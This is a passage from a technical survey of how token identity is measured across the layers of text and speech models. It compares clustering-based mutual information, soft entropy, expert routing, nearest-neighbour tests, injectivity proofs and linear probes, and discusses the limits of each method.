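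"Is", "are", "was" and "were" have similar embeddings in all three models. Voita and colleagues plotted many occurrences of them at each layer with t-SNE, which arranges vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. In the LM and the translation encoder, the four words became mixed together at higher layers, while in the MLM they ended up separate. For the MLM plot, they masked 15% of the tokens, as in training. The masked occurrences formed their own group in the first layer and then moved towards the words they stood for. The plots illustrate how a state can still indicate a form of "be" after it no longer shows which one, but they cover only four words, and t-SNE distorts larger distances.

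Voita and colleagues used projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis to measure how much each layer alters the states. The method takes two sets of vectors for the same token occurrences, for example from layers 3 and 4, and finds the linear combinations of each set that correlate most strongly. The similarity is 1 if each set is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The method would therefore show no change for a layer that only rotated or stretched its input, although stretching could alter k-means clusters.

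Voita and colleagues measured how much each layer changed the states of all tokens in 5,000 sentences. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the states less than the one before. The LM and the MLM showed no steady decline, which fits the idea that their layers first add context to the states and then reorganise them for prediction. Differences between models depended much more on the training task than on the random initial parameters. The translation encoder and the MLM were more similar to each other than either was to the LM.

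Splitting the tokens by frequency gave further evidence of two stages in the MLM. In the LM and the translation encoder, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones, although in the LM the difference shrank towards the top layers. In the MLM, rare tokens changed more during the reconstruction stage, plausibly because a general representation of the context is already close to that of a common word and has to change more to become that of a rare one.

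A related test showed that the training input matters as well as the prediction target. Voita and colleagues prevented other positions from attending to a chosen token at one layer and measured how much the states at those positions changed. Rare tokens generally had the most influence, except in the MLM's lower layers. The researchers suspected that the MLM had learned not to rely on individual tokens because some of its training input was false. When they retrained the LM and the translation model with 10% of input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared in those models too.

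Nearest neighbours can also show which properties besides token identity bring states together. In higher layers of the LM, states close to each other were less likely to share the preceding token and more likely to share the following one. Voita and colleagues also labelled each word with a supertag, a detailed grammatical category that specifies what the word combines with on its left and right. The LM's states first took on the left-hand part, then lost it as the right-hand part emerged. In the MLM, adjacent tokens mattered most at the second layer and less after that. Position in the sentence faded in the LM and the MLM but was still visible in the translation encoder's last layer, where word order is useful to the decoder.

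### Untrained recurrent networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained LSTMs with LSTMs whose parameters were still random. They froze each network and trained a small classifier to identify words from its hidden states, using about 1,000 word types of medium frequency. The classifier did worse on every trained network than on the untrained ones. Voita and colleagues also applied their account to this earlier result, arguing that training makes a network discard input that its task does not need.

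Training helped with grammar. With all the labelled data, the best trained networks reached 97.0% accuracy on parts of speech and 93.1% on supertags, compared with 93.8% and 85.4% for the untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman suspected that classifiers for the untrained networks were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. With only 1% of the labelled data, the untrained networks' best part-of-speech result from a hidden layer fell to 74.5%, while the best trained result was still 94.8%.

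The word test is less directly related to the layer profiles than Voita and colleagues' description suggests. The classifier had to identify a word at a different position from the state's own, such as two places earlier, so the test measured how much of the surrounding text a state retained. An LM could retain its current token well and still do badly on this test.

The explanation that networks discard information their task does not require may also be incomplete. Some of the trained networks were autoencoders, which were trained to reproduce their own input and did so almost perfectly. That task requires the identity of every word, though not necessarily in a form that a classifier could recover from one neighbouring state.

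### How far the evidence reaches

Voita and colleagues report the same findings, including the shapes of the curves, with different random initial parameters and with training sets of 2.5 million and 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs and 2.5 million, 5.8 million and 38 million English-French sentence pairs. The input was always English, the source language of both language pairs.

The study used a single cluster count, 10,000, and reported no chance level. Sparse counts would make the LM's fall and the MLM's dip look shallower, whereas k-means' bias toward common tokens could exaggerate them. The sizes of these drops are therefore less certain than their direction, which the nearest-neighbour test supports. The study also reports its results only as plots.

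It is uncertain how well the shapes carry over to larger models. In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) trained linear decoders to recover the input tokens from the layers of two existing models. In the LM OPT-2.7b, recovery improved sharply from the lowest layer, peaked in the middle and then declined. In the masked model RoBERTa-large, it declined gradually from the first layer to the last.

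The later decline in OPT agrees with the 2019 LM curve, but the early improvement does not. The improvement probably shows that the token became easier for a linear decoder to read, since an LM's starting vector is built from the token's own embedding. RoBERTa's developers used the 80-10-10 mixture, so we would expect a late recovery based on Wettig and colleagues' experiment, but Wang and colleagues found none. Their two models also differ in size and training data, and decoding accuracy and cluster information are different measures, so the disagreement could come from the method or from the models. Running the k-means estimate and the linear decoder on the same layers of RoBERTa would help settle which.

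## Later measurements in speech models and large language models

Speech researchers adopted the k-means estimate almost unchanged, using phones and words instead of tokens as labels. Most recent work on large language models addresses the same question but replaces the clusters, the labels or both.

### Phones and words in wav2vec 2.0

In the speech model wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layers combine neighbouring stretches of raw audio into a sequence of short frames, which a Transformer then processes. During training, the model has to pick out the true content of a masked stretch from a set of distractors. Pasad and colleagues analysed a 12-layer version trained on 960 hours of speech and two 24-layer versions, one trained on the same 960 hours and the other on 60,000 hours.

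In the 12-layer model, information about phones peaked around layers 6 and 7, and information about words followed a similar curve. In the 24-layer model with more training data, phone information peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, with a dip between them, while word information stayed about level from layer 12 to layer 18. Pasad and colleagues interpreted the dip as a sign that the layers between the peaks retain less local sound and more content from the surrounding speech. A 24-layer model trained on only 960 hours had no dip, so they attributed the dip to the larger training set, not the number of layers.

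These curves rise before they fall, whereas the 2019 curves for text start high. Much of the difference comes from how the labels relate to the input. A text model receives the token itself, so its starting vector already identifies the token, but a speech model has to infer the phone or word from a waveform.

The output of the convolutional layers, which is the Transformer's input, is a closer counterpart to token identity. Pasad and colleagues compared every layer with this input, using the same canonical correlation method as Voita and colleagues. The similarity fell towards the middle layers and then rose again, much like the 2019 curve for the masked language model, but the last two layers did not follow this pattern. When they masked segments of the audio and looked only at those segments, phone and word information went up in the last two layers and down in the others.

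Pasad and colleagues noticed from the profiles that the top layers contained less of the information that speech recognition needs, so they reset the top one to three layers of the 12-layer model to random values before training it to transcribe speech. This lowered the word error rate on the cleaner test set from 49.0% to 44.1% with ten minutes of transcribed training speech, and from 11.3% to 10.9% with ten hours.

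### What the word table can support

The height of the word curve is much less informative than its shape. Pasad and colleagues filled the count table only with held-out segments. The word table has about 6,900 segments in 2.5 million cells, which gives a chance level of about 5.4 nats out of a maximum of 6.2, as calculated earlier. The phone table is better filled, with 7,600 segments in 19,500 cells, and the same calculation gives a chance level of about 1.2 nats out of a maximum of 3.6.

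Counting the 427,000 training segments instead would have lowered the chance level for words to about 1.9 nats. The cluster centres would then have been fitted to the same vectors that were counted, but this would have been a smaller problem than the higher chance level, because there were about 85 vectors per cluster and the fitting used no labels.

Pasad and colleagues report no estimate with shuffled labels, but they report a second test that needs no clusters. It uses all 2.9 million pairs of 2,400 spoken segments, drawn from 300 longer words, and labels a pair as the same word if the two vectors point in similar enough directions. The score is the average precision over all possible thresholds. In every version of the model, the curve of this score across layers correlated highly with the mutual information curve for words. Sparse counts can't affect this test, so the agreement supports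 the positions of the peaks, but it doesn't establish how many nats of word identity any layer contains.

### How the training target moves the peak

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, extended the comparison to eleven speech models and replaced the k-means estimate with canonical correlation. They measured the correlation between the hidden states and one-hot vectors of the phone or word labels. The score is at most 1. It requires no choice of K and no count table, but it detects only linear relations.

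They also split the data more carefully, using 80% of each sample's roughly 7,000 segments to find the correlated directions, 10% to tune the method and 10% to compute the score. Each published value is the average of nine scores, from three samples with three splits each.

The position of the peak depended on the training target. Models trained to recover the output of their own convolutional layers, such as wav2vec 2.0, tended to have the most phone and word information in intermediate layers and less at the top. HuBERT and similar models, which learn to predict cluster numbers taken from a hidden layer of a Transformer, had the most in higher layers. Hsu and colleagues had found that phone information peaked at a lower layer in the first version of HuBERT, whose targets came from the sound spectrum. The content of the target may therefore matter more than the form of the training task.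 In a network with random parameters, the states hardly changed from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these profiles.

*An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (Clark, Cevoli and colleagues, 2024) provides a more controlled test by comparing versions of MR-HuBERT with and without each of its two changes to HuBERT. MR-HuBERT's middle layers process speech in coarser time steps and have an additional prediction target. Its designers expected the coarser steps to favour larger units such as words. Clark and colleagues used canonical correlation as well as k-means with the same 500 and 5,000 clusters as Pasad and colleagues.

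Most versions had peaks in word information near the middle and top of the network. The middle peak remained when the time steps were uniform, but disappeared without the additional target. Speech recognition followed the same pattern, with word error rates of 5.85% for the full model, 5.82% with uniform time steps and 6.35% without the additional target.

### Attention and feed-forward layers in small text models

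Lu and colleagues used the estimate to work out how much attention and the feed-forward networks each contribute to a prediction. They measured information about the output token before and after each part, added up the increases, and took each part's share of the total as its contribution.

The researchers wanted to explain why models with very wide feed-forward networks do worse on other tasks than standard models with the same pre-training performance. The inner layer of the wide networks was 32 times the width of the hidden state, instead of the usual four times. In both BERT, a masked language model, and GPT, a left-to-right one, the feed-forward networks contributed a larger share of the information in the wide version. The nearest-mean classifier described earlier, which takes less compute, gave the same result for these small models and for larger ones.

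They then tested whether the share mattered by moving part of each wide feed-forward network inside the attention layer, where its output could affect the prediction only through the combination of positions. As they moved more of it, the classifier attributed less to the part that remained outside. Predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text generally improved, except in GPT when nothing was left outside attention.

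The intervention makes their explanation more convincing than the mutual information alone would. Subtracting the estimate before a layer from the one after it removes any error common to both, but the error from sparse counts can change as the clusters become more or less specific to tokens. For BERT, the count table included only masked positions, so the estimates use only a fraction of the 6.94 million sampled tokens. The classifier is prone to different errors, so its agreement with the clusters suggests that neither method's errors produced the result. Its percentages measure prediction accuracy, though, and can't be read as the share of bits retained.

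### Random directions instead of clusters

The amount of computation is a much greater problem in current models. The largest OLMo 2 model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers and 150 saved training checkpoints. Measuring token information in every layer at every checkpoint with k-means would take 9,600 clusterings. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) instead used soft entropy, which needs no clustering and only one pass of the text through each checkpoint.

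The method scales each hidden state h to length 1 and compares it with n random directions w₁, …, wₙ, which stay fixed throughout. Conklin and colleagues used 100. Each state gets a weight on every direction:

qᵢ(h) = exp(cos(h, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(h, wⱼ)/ε).

The weights add up to 1, and directions closer to the state get more weight. A small ε puts nearly all the weight on the closest direction, while a large ε spreads it across many directions. Cosines between random directions are close to zero in high-dimensional spaces, so ε has to shrink as the states gain dimensions. Conklin and colleagues set it to about 1/√(2d log n) for d-dimensional states.

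Averaging the weights over all states in a layer gives a distribution q̄. Averaging them only over the occurrences of token t gives q̄ₜ. The information about the token is

I = [H(q̄) − Σₜ p(t) H(q̄ₜ)] / log n.

Conklin and colleagues then average this value over all layers.

Suppose there are two directions and two equally frequent tokens, A and B. Every state of A has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two directions, and every state of B has 0.1 and 0.9. The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit. Each token's distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If each state counted only towards its closest direction, as in k-means, the result would be 1 bit. The soft weights therefore lower the estimate even when the tokens are perfectly separate.

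Three other differences from k-means affect the result. First, the random directions aren't placed where the states are. If all the states in a layer point in similar directions, they get similar weights, and the estimate is low even if each token has a compact cluster of its own. Second, the method ignores the states' lengths, which k-means normally takes into account. Third, the divisor is log n, not H(T). The highest value Conklin and colleagues found for the current token in any open-weight model was 0.15, which is 15% of log₂ 100, or about 1 bit. It doesn't mean that the model retained 15% of the token's identity.

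The text was 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. The labels were the current token, for information about the input, and the next token, for information about the output. Conklin and colleagues also used longer labels, made up of the current token with up to three tokens before it, and of the next two, three or four tokens. The chain rule then separates the contributions. For the current token xₜ and the one before it,

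I(Z; xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = I(Z; xₜ) + I(Z; xₜ₋₁ | xₜ),

where Z is the soft code and the last term is what the state indicates about the previous token once the current one is known.

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, information about the next token rose early in training, then held steady while information about the current token fell. The fall began roughly when the model's prediction error started to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model went through the same two phases. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated, and ended with a larger share of information about the current token and a smaller share about context. The 7-billion model's overall pattern was the same with 50 directions instead of 100 and with two other text collections, although the values changed.

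Conklin and colleagues also compared the token information in 47 open-weight models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. Models with less information about the current token tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.38. Information about the next token was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.08), but the ratio of next-token to current-token information had a correlation of 0.52 with them. The models differ in size, training data and other respects, so these correlations don't show that discarding token identity improves a model.

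The ratio needs more care with longer labels. A sequence of four tokens may occur only once in the sample, in which case its distribution q̄ₜ is the weights of a single state. If every label occurred once, the input and output labels would give the same value, and the ratio would be 1 for any model. Conklin and colleagues found ratios closer to 1 with longer contexts and interpret this as better compression, but sparse labels also push the ratio toward 1. They consider their estimates for up to three tokens reliable because these settle by about 5,000 passages, and they treat those for four as noisy.

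Their results show how the whole network changes during training, but not which layers lose token identity. Because the method calculates a value for each layer before averaging, anyone who uses it can plot the values by layer without further computation.

### Expert choices as a ready-made code

Some models already assign each token to a discrete group at every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per token, so each layer has 35,960 possible sets of experts. The set chosen for a token depends only on the vector h that the router receives, so it can replace the cluster number C in I(T;C), and the bound I(T;C) ≤ I(T;h) still holds.

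Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, recorded which set of experts a model chose at each layer for 100 million tokens. If the model used all possible sets equally often, each layer's choice would have an entropy of 15.1 bits. The measured entropy averaged 8.6 bits per layer, for a sum of 206 bits over the 24 layers. A small neural network given one token's choices from all layers identified the token correctly 63% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 201,088. The choices together therefore retain a large part of token identity, even though each one is much coarser than a hidden state.

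Nuriyev and Kulp computed plug-in mutual information between the expert sets chosen at different layers, rather than between the token and the expert set at each layer. The first seven layers shared much information with one another, while layers around the eleventh shared less with earlier or later ones. Two layers have up to 1.3 billion combinations of expert sets, far more than the number of tokens, and Nuriyev and Kulp used the mutual information values mainly for qualitative comparison.

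A token profile would be easier to estimate. With the 1,000 most frequent types, the table would have about 36 million cells, and under the 1/rank rule 100 million tokens would include about 59 million occurrences of those types. The chance level would be about half a bit if the model used all sets of experts equally often, but it doesn't, so the level is probably lower in practice. The analyst doesn't need to cluster the states, but also can't vary the number of groups. The router is also trained to improve predictions, so it can send two tokens to the same experts even when their states are far apart.

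### How long states stay grouped by word

The most direct recent evidence on depth comes from a nearest-neighbour analysis. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took four-sentence passages from English Wikipedia and cut each off at a noun in the last sentence. They saved the hidden state of the final token at every layer. Each dataset had 10,000 passages divided equally among a chosen number of nouns, from one noun with 10,000 passages to 10,000 nouns with one passage each.

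If m passages end in the same noun, each passage's state has m − 1 others that share its noun. Osman and colleagues measured the share of each state's m − 1 nearest neighbours that had the same noun. This share is 1 only if all the other states for that noun are closer than any state for a different noun. In Qwen3-8B, their main model, the share was close to 1 through the early and middle layers for every vocabulary size. It declined in the later layers, most clearly for large vocabularies, where it ended at about 0.2 to 0.4.

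Even these final values are far above chance. With 5,000 nouns and two passages for each, a neighbour picked at random would match about once in 10,000 tries. The test also becomes harder as the vocabulary grows, because each state has fewer matches and more competing words. The lower scores for large vocabularies therefore don't show that the model represents those nouns less distinctly.

The test comes from a study of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points effectively varies. The estimator compares the distances from each state to its k-th nearest neighbour and to the neighbour halfway there. When k is smaller than m, both neighbours can be occurrences of the same word as the state, so the estimate reflects how one word varies with context. When k is at least 2m, both must be occurrences of other words, so the estimate reflects how the vocabulary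 is arranged. Osman and colleagues predicted that the change between the two would begin at k = m if states of the same word lie close together. It did in all eight models they tested, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. This is indirect evidence that these models all group states by word.

Their first example also shows that the choice of words can reverse a comparison. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 types and the preposition sample about 43. When each class had 25 types with 400 occurrences per type, prepositions had the higher dimension.

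A different measurement puts the main change earlier in some models. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and three further-trained versions of each, then tested the models on mathematics problems. Without the earliest layers, the models could no longer write coherent text. Among the later layers, removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced accuracy by as much as 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10% to 30%.

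To see what changed at those layers, they ran one long prompt of 14 mathematics problems with solutions through each model. They divided the states at each layer into 50 k-means clusters and computed the normalised mutual information between those clusters and the clusters at layer 0, which here means the output of the first Transformer layer. They normalised by the mean of the two cluster entropies. The score dropped sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, the regions that contain the critical layers. With a prompt of 20 trivia questions and answers, the score stayed nearly flat.

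This score measures agreement between two clusterings and doesn't use token labels. Suppose the tokens are "2", "3", "+" and "−", all equally frequent. Layer 0 puts the digits in one cluster and the operators in another, while a later layer groups "2" with "+" and "3" with "−". The clusterings have no mutual information, so the score is zero, but each still gives 1 bit of information about the token. A low score shows that the model has regrouped its states, which it can do without losing token identity. Nepal and colleagues interpret the drop as a mixing of different kinds of token that may help with reasoning, and describe the analysis as exploratory.

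Prompt length could explain part of the difference between the two tasks, because trivia questions are much shorter than worked solutions, and unrelated clusterings score higher by chance when there are fewer tokens. With 50 equal clusters, two unrelated clusterings would score about 0.4 if the trivia prompt had 500 tokens and about 0.1 if the mathematics prompt had 3,000. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Nepal and colleagues found similar trends with as few as ten clusters, where unrelated clusterings of 500 tokens would score less than 0.04. Shuffling one set of cluster numbers for each prompt would show how much of the flat curve is due to chance.

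### Which results can be compared

The studies use the same vocabulary of information and clusters for measurements that differ in almost every other respect:

| Study | Label | Grouping of states | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasad and colleagues (2021) | spoken phone or word | 500 or 5,000 k-means clusters | nats, up to 3.6 or 6.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | output token | 2,000 k-means clusters | share of the total increase |
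| Conklin and colleagues | current or next token, or longer sequences | soft weights on 100 random directions | fraction of log 100, averaged over layers |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | expert set at another layer | expert set | bits |
| Osman and colleagues | noun at the end of a passage | nearest neighbours | share of neighbours with the same noun |
| Nepal and colleagues | cluster at layer 0 | 50 k-means clusters | fraction of the mean cluster entropy |

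Values from different rows cannot be compared directly. A score of 0.3 could mean a low share of matching neighbours, a high soft-entropy value or, for two clusterings of a short prompt, agreement no better than chance.

The influence of the training target is the most consistent finding. It appears in the 2019 models, in the masked language models that differed only in how their input was corrupted, and in speech models measured with both clusters and correlations. The evidence is strongest where researchers changed the target and kept the rest of the model the same, as in the MR-HuBERT comparison.

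Token identity again declines towards the top of left-to-right models, but the decline starts at different depths. In the 2019 model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer, whereas in Qwen3-8B words stayed almost perfectly grouped until the later layers. The 2019 model had six layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. The 2019 test words were the most frequent tokens, including many function words, while Osman and colleagues used nouns. The 2019 neighbour test also chose competitors with similar embeddings, while most of the competing nouns in the newer test were unrelated. Any of these differences could have delayed the decline in Qwen3-8B.

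The drop in cluster agreement that Nepal and colleagues found in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B should not be counted as another case of this decline. Osman and colleagues found the change in intrinsic dimension at the predicted point in the closely related Llama-3-8B, which suggests that states of the same word still lie close together there. The middle layers may move groups of words relative to each other while keeping each word's states together. Computing both scores on the same layers and text would test this.

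Conklin and colleagues found that more capable models have less information about the current token. None of the other studies has a closely comparable finding. Their result depends on a measure that ignores the length of the states and uses only 100 directions. Running k-means with token labels on a few of the same models, with a chance level for each layer, would show whether the ranking of models holds.

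## Whether a falling curve means the token has been lost

I(T;C) may fall from one layer to the next because the hidden states contain less information about the token, or because they contain just as much in a form that k-means no longer picks out. The curve alone can't be used to distinguish between these two cases.

### A two-axis example

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is +1 if the token is A and −1 if it is B. The second is +10 or −10, depending only on the context. All four combinations are equally frequent, so H(T) is 1 bit.

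With two clusters, k-means can split the states by context or by token. Splitting by context is the better solution because it leaves every state at a distance of 1 from its centre, compared with 10 for splitting by token. K-means++ starting centres lead to the context split 99.5% of the time. With this split, each cluster contains A and B equally often, so the mutual information is 0 bits. A third cluster separates A from B in one of the two contexts, which gives 0.5 bits. With four clusters, each combination of token and context has its own cluster, and the result is the full 1 bit.

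If we now divide the second number by 100, it becomes +0.1 or −0.1. The states lose no information, since multiplying by 100 restores them. But the token now accounts for the larger distances between states, so two clusters are enough to give 1 bit.

A linear probe trained to predict the token needs only the sign of the first number, so it identifies the token every time in both versions.

Real hidden states vary with context in many directions, and the combinations multiply. Suppose the context sets several independent numbers, each +10 or −10, and k-means finds the best arrangement of 10,000 clusters:

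| Context numbers | Possible contexts | I(T;C), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 0.22 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 0 |

With 13 context numbers, there are 8,192 contexts and 1,808 more clusters than contexts. Each spare cluster separates A from B in one context, so they are separated in 22% of contexts. With 14, there are fewer clusters than contexts, so none are spare. If each layer of a network added one context number, the curve would drop from its maximum to zero over two layers, although the number that encodes the token never changed.

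### Exact mutual information in deterministic networks

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, raised a more basic objection to curves of this kind. In a deterministic network with strictly monotone nonlinearities, such as tanh, different inputs give different outputs at every layer for almost all weights. Each layer's output then identifies the input exactly, so for a discrete input X, the true mutual information is H(X) at every layer throughout training.

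Repeating the binning on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network with smaller and smaller bins made the curves converge on the entropy of the network's 4,096 equally likely inputs, about 8.3 nats. The compression seen with larger bins was therefore caused by the bin size.

To find out what the binned estimate does measure, they added a little random noise to each neuron's output, which blurs together inputs whose outputs are close. With this noise, the mutual information between the input and the output is no longer constant. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that can still be told apart, and it fell during training when the outputs for inputs of the same class moved closer together. Outputs also formed clusters in ordinary networks without noise, and there the binned estimate tracked the clustering. Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance. On handwritten digits, the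 networks made an average of 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 at 0.5.

Geiger gives a geometric account of the same effect, using 512 data points in four equally large classes. If a layer keeps all the points distinct, its true information about them is 9 bits. With tiny bins, the estimate is also about 9 bits. If each class forms a tight group in its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits, and if all the points fall into one bin, it is zero. In each case, the layer may still have kept all the information. Geiger also notes that estimates need not obey the data-processing inequality, although the true values must. An estimate can therefore rise from one layer to the next because the upper layer spreads its points further apart.

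With a fixed grid, shrinking all the outputs has the same effect as enlarging the bins. K-means avoids this problem, but its result still depends on relative distances. In the two-axis example, the context numbers determined the clusters because they were larger than the token number.

### Distinct prompts have distinct states

The argument about monotone nonlinearities doesn't carry over directly to Transformers, because they contain steps that can map different vectors to the same result. Layer normalisation, for example, gives every vector a standard mean and spread. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless proves that left-to-right models almost surely give different prompts different hidden states at the last token.

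Their proof considers the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. To show that it isn't zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that separate the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, they switch off everything except the embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head to copy information from the first position where the prompts differ. Random initial parameters therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same last-token state. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability that any two of them share a state is also zero. A step of gradient descent almost never maps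 a region with volume to one without, so training preserves the result.

The consequence for token identity takes one further step. A left-to-right model can't look ahead, so the state at any position is the last-token state of the prompt that ends there. If different prompts never share a state, the state identifies the whole prompt, including its last token, and so

H(T|h) = 0 and I(T;h) = H(T).

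In such a model, I(T;h) is the same at every layer. Clustering discards the difference between I(T;h) and I(T;C), so a falling I(T;C) curve means that k-means is discarding more information about the token, not that the states have lost any.

The same reasoning applies to information about the next token. A state that identifies the prompt contains everything the prompt reveals about what comes next, from the first layer onwards. When the curve for the output token rises through the upper layers, the states aren't gaining information about the next token either. They are arranging it so that it determines the clusters. (There is some irony in this. Counting raw vectors without any clustering gives H(T) at every layer purely because no vector occurs twice, and for left-to-right models that useless count happens to be correct.)

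Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as identical if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found no collisions at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 at the last layer. A second test is more directly relevant to token identity. They took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every vocabulary entry to each, and compared the results. For Gemma3-1B, this produced over 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

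### Limits of the proof

The proof covers only the last layer, but the first test covers the others as well. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the proof to each layer separately. At any layer, either some pair of prompts has the same vector whatever the parameters are, or almost no parameters give two prompts the same vector. Layer 0, the starting vector, falls under the first case, because two prompts of equal length that end in the same token have the same vector there. That vector still identifies the token, so the conclusion about I(T;h) still holds.

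Both proofs assume smooth activation functions such as GELU. They don't cover the original Transformer, which used ReLU, because ReLU's graph has a corner at zero. Von Strauss also excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common in training. The collision tests are therefore better evidence than the theorem for large models in use.

A further assumption is exact arithmetic. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes up to 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. The current token needs at most 17 bits, so it is much less likely to be lost than the whole prompt.

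Coarser rounding can cause collisions in practice. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when hidden states were rounded to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after reducing the weights to 4 bits, which doesn't round the hidden states. Von Strauss also found that distances between states grow with depth mainly because the vectors get longer. After correction for length, the distances stay roughly the same.

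Neither paper covers masked language models or translation encoders, where the state at one position depends on tokens on both sides. A similar argument may hold for them on unaltered text. If so, the recovery in the 2019 curve for the MLM would also be a change in arrangement. The argument could not apply to the original token at masked or randomly replaced positions, because that token isn't in the input.

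### Information that is present but hard to read

If H(T|h) = 0, the state contains all the information needed to identify the token, but recovering the token may still be hard, as it is with an encrypted message. Nikolaou and colleagues provide a recovery method called SIPIT. Starting from the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state. It recovered every token in 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the states of GPT-2 Small, taking about 28 seconds per prompt. But it needs the model's parameters and the states at every position, and it uses the tokens it has already recovered to find the next one. Recovering a token from a single state, without knowing the preceding text, is harder.

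Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a related search on GPT-2's last layer. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% in a second run with more search steps and more candidate tokens, so most of the errors were near misses. The errors were concentrated among frequent function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours, while the search recovered content words almost perfectly. The 2019 curves cover many frequent function words, so they describe tokens that are unusually easy to confuse.

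### Recovering tokens from BERT

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether a linear map is enough to recover the input token from the hidden states of BERT, a 12-layer masked language model. They ran 408 examples through BERT and, for each layer, trained a linear map from the hidden state to the input vector at the same position. They then checked, on sentences not used for training, whether the correct input vector was the one closest to the map's output among all the input vectors in the same sentence.

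Looking up the nearest input vector without the map worked well through layer 4, then became steadily less accurate, whereas accuracy with the map was still 93% at the last layer. Comparing directions worked better than comparing distances, and Brunner and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes token identity mostly in the direction of a state. The encoding also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 was right less than 70% of the time at layers 11 and 12, while one trained on layer 12 was more accurate on the lower layers than on layer 12 itself.

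As in the two-axis example, a linear map could still recover the tokens in this real model while the states took in more context. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how sensitive each state was to each input vector. The token at the state's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. For about 30% of the states in the last two layers, some other token had a larger share.

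The 93% overstates how much token identity remains, though. The examples had 58 tokens on average, and choosing among 58 equally likely candidates takes 5.9 bits, compared with 14.9 bits for BERT's full vocabulary of 30,522. The other tokens in a sentence are also easy to rule out. If a state indicated only that the token was a form of "be", the lookup would usually succeed, because few sentences contain both "is" and "are". In the 2019 plots, distinctions like the one between "is" and "are" disappeared from the upper layers of the LM and the translation encoder. Each input vector also includes the position embedding, so a map could find the right vector from its position alone. Brunner and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because earlier research had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

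Looking up the nearest token embedding without a trained map can fail badly when the whole vocabulary is searched. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) traced one film review through a BERT model fine-tuned on sentiment in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. Up to layer 9, the nearest embedding for the word "ashamed" was its own. By layer 11 it was no longer among the five nearest, and at the last layer those five included "2005" and "courses". This is only one review, and a linear map might have recovered the word.

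### A lower bound from a probe

A probe that gives probabilities can turn this kind of test into a measurement in bits. Let q(t|h) be the probability that the probe assigns to token t after reading state h. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|h) over the true tokens in held-out text. This average splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(T|h) + D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities p(t|h) and the probe's. D can't be negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(T|h), and therefore

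I(T;h) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

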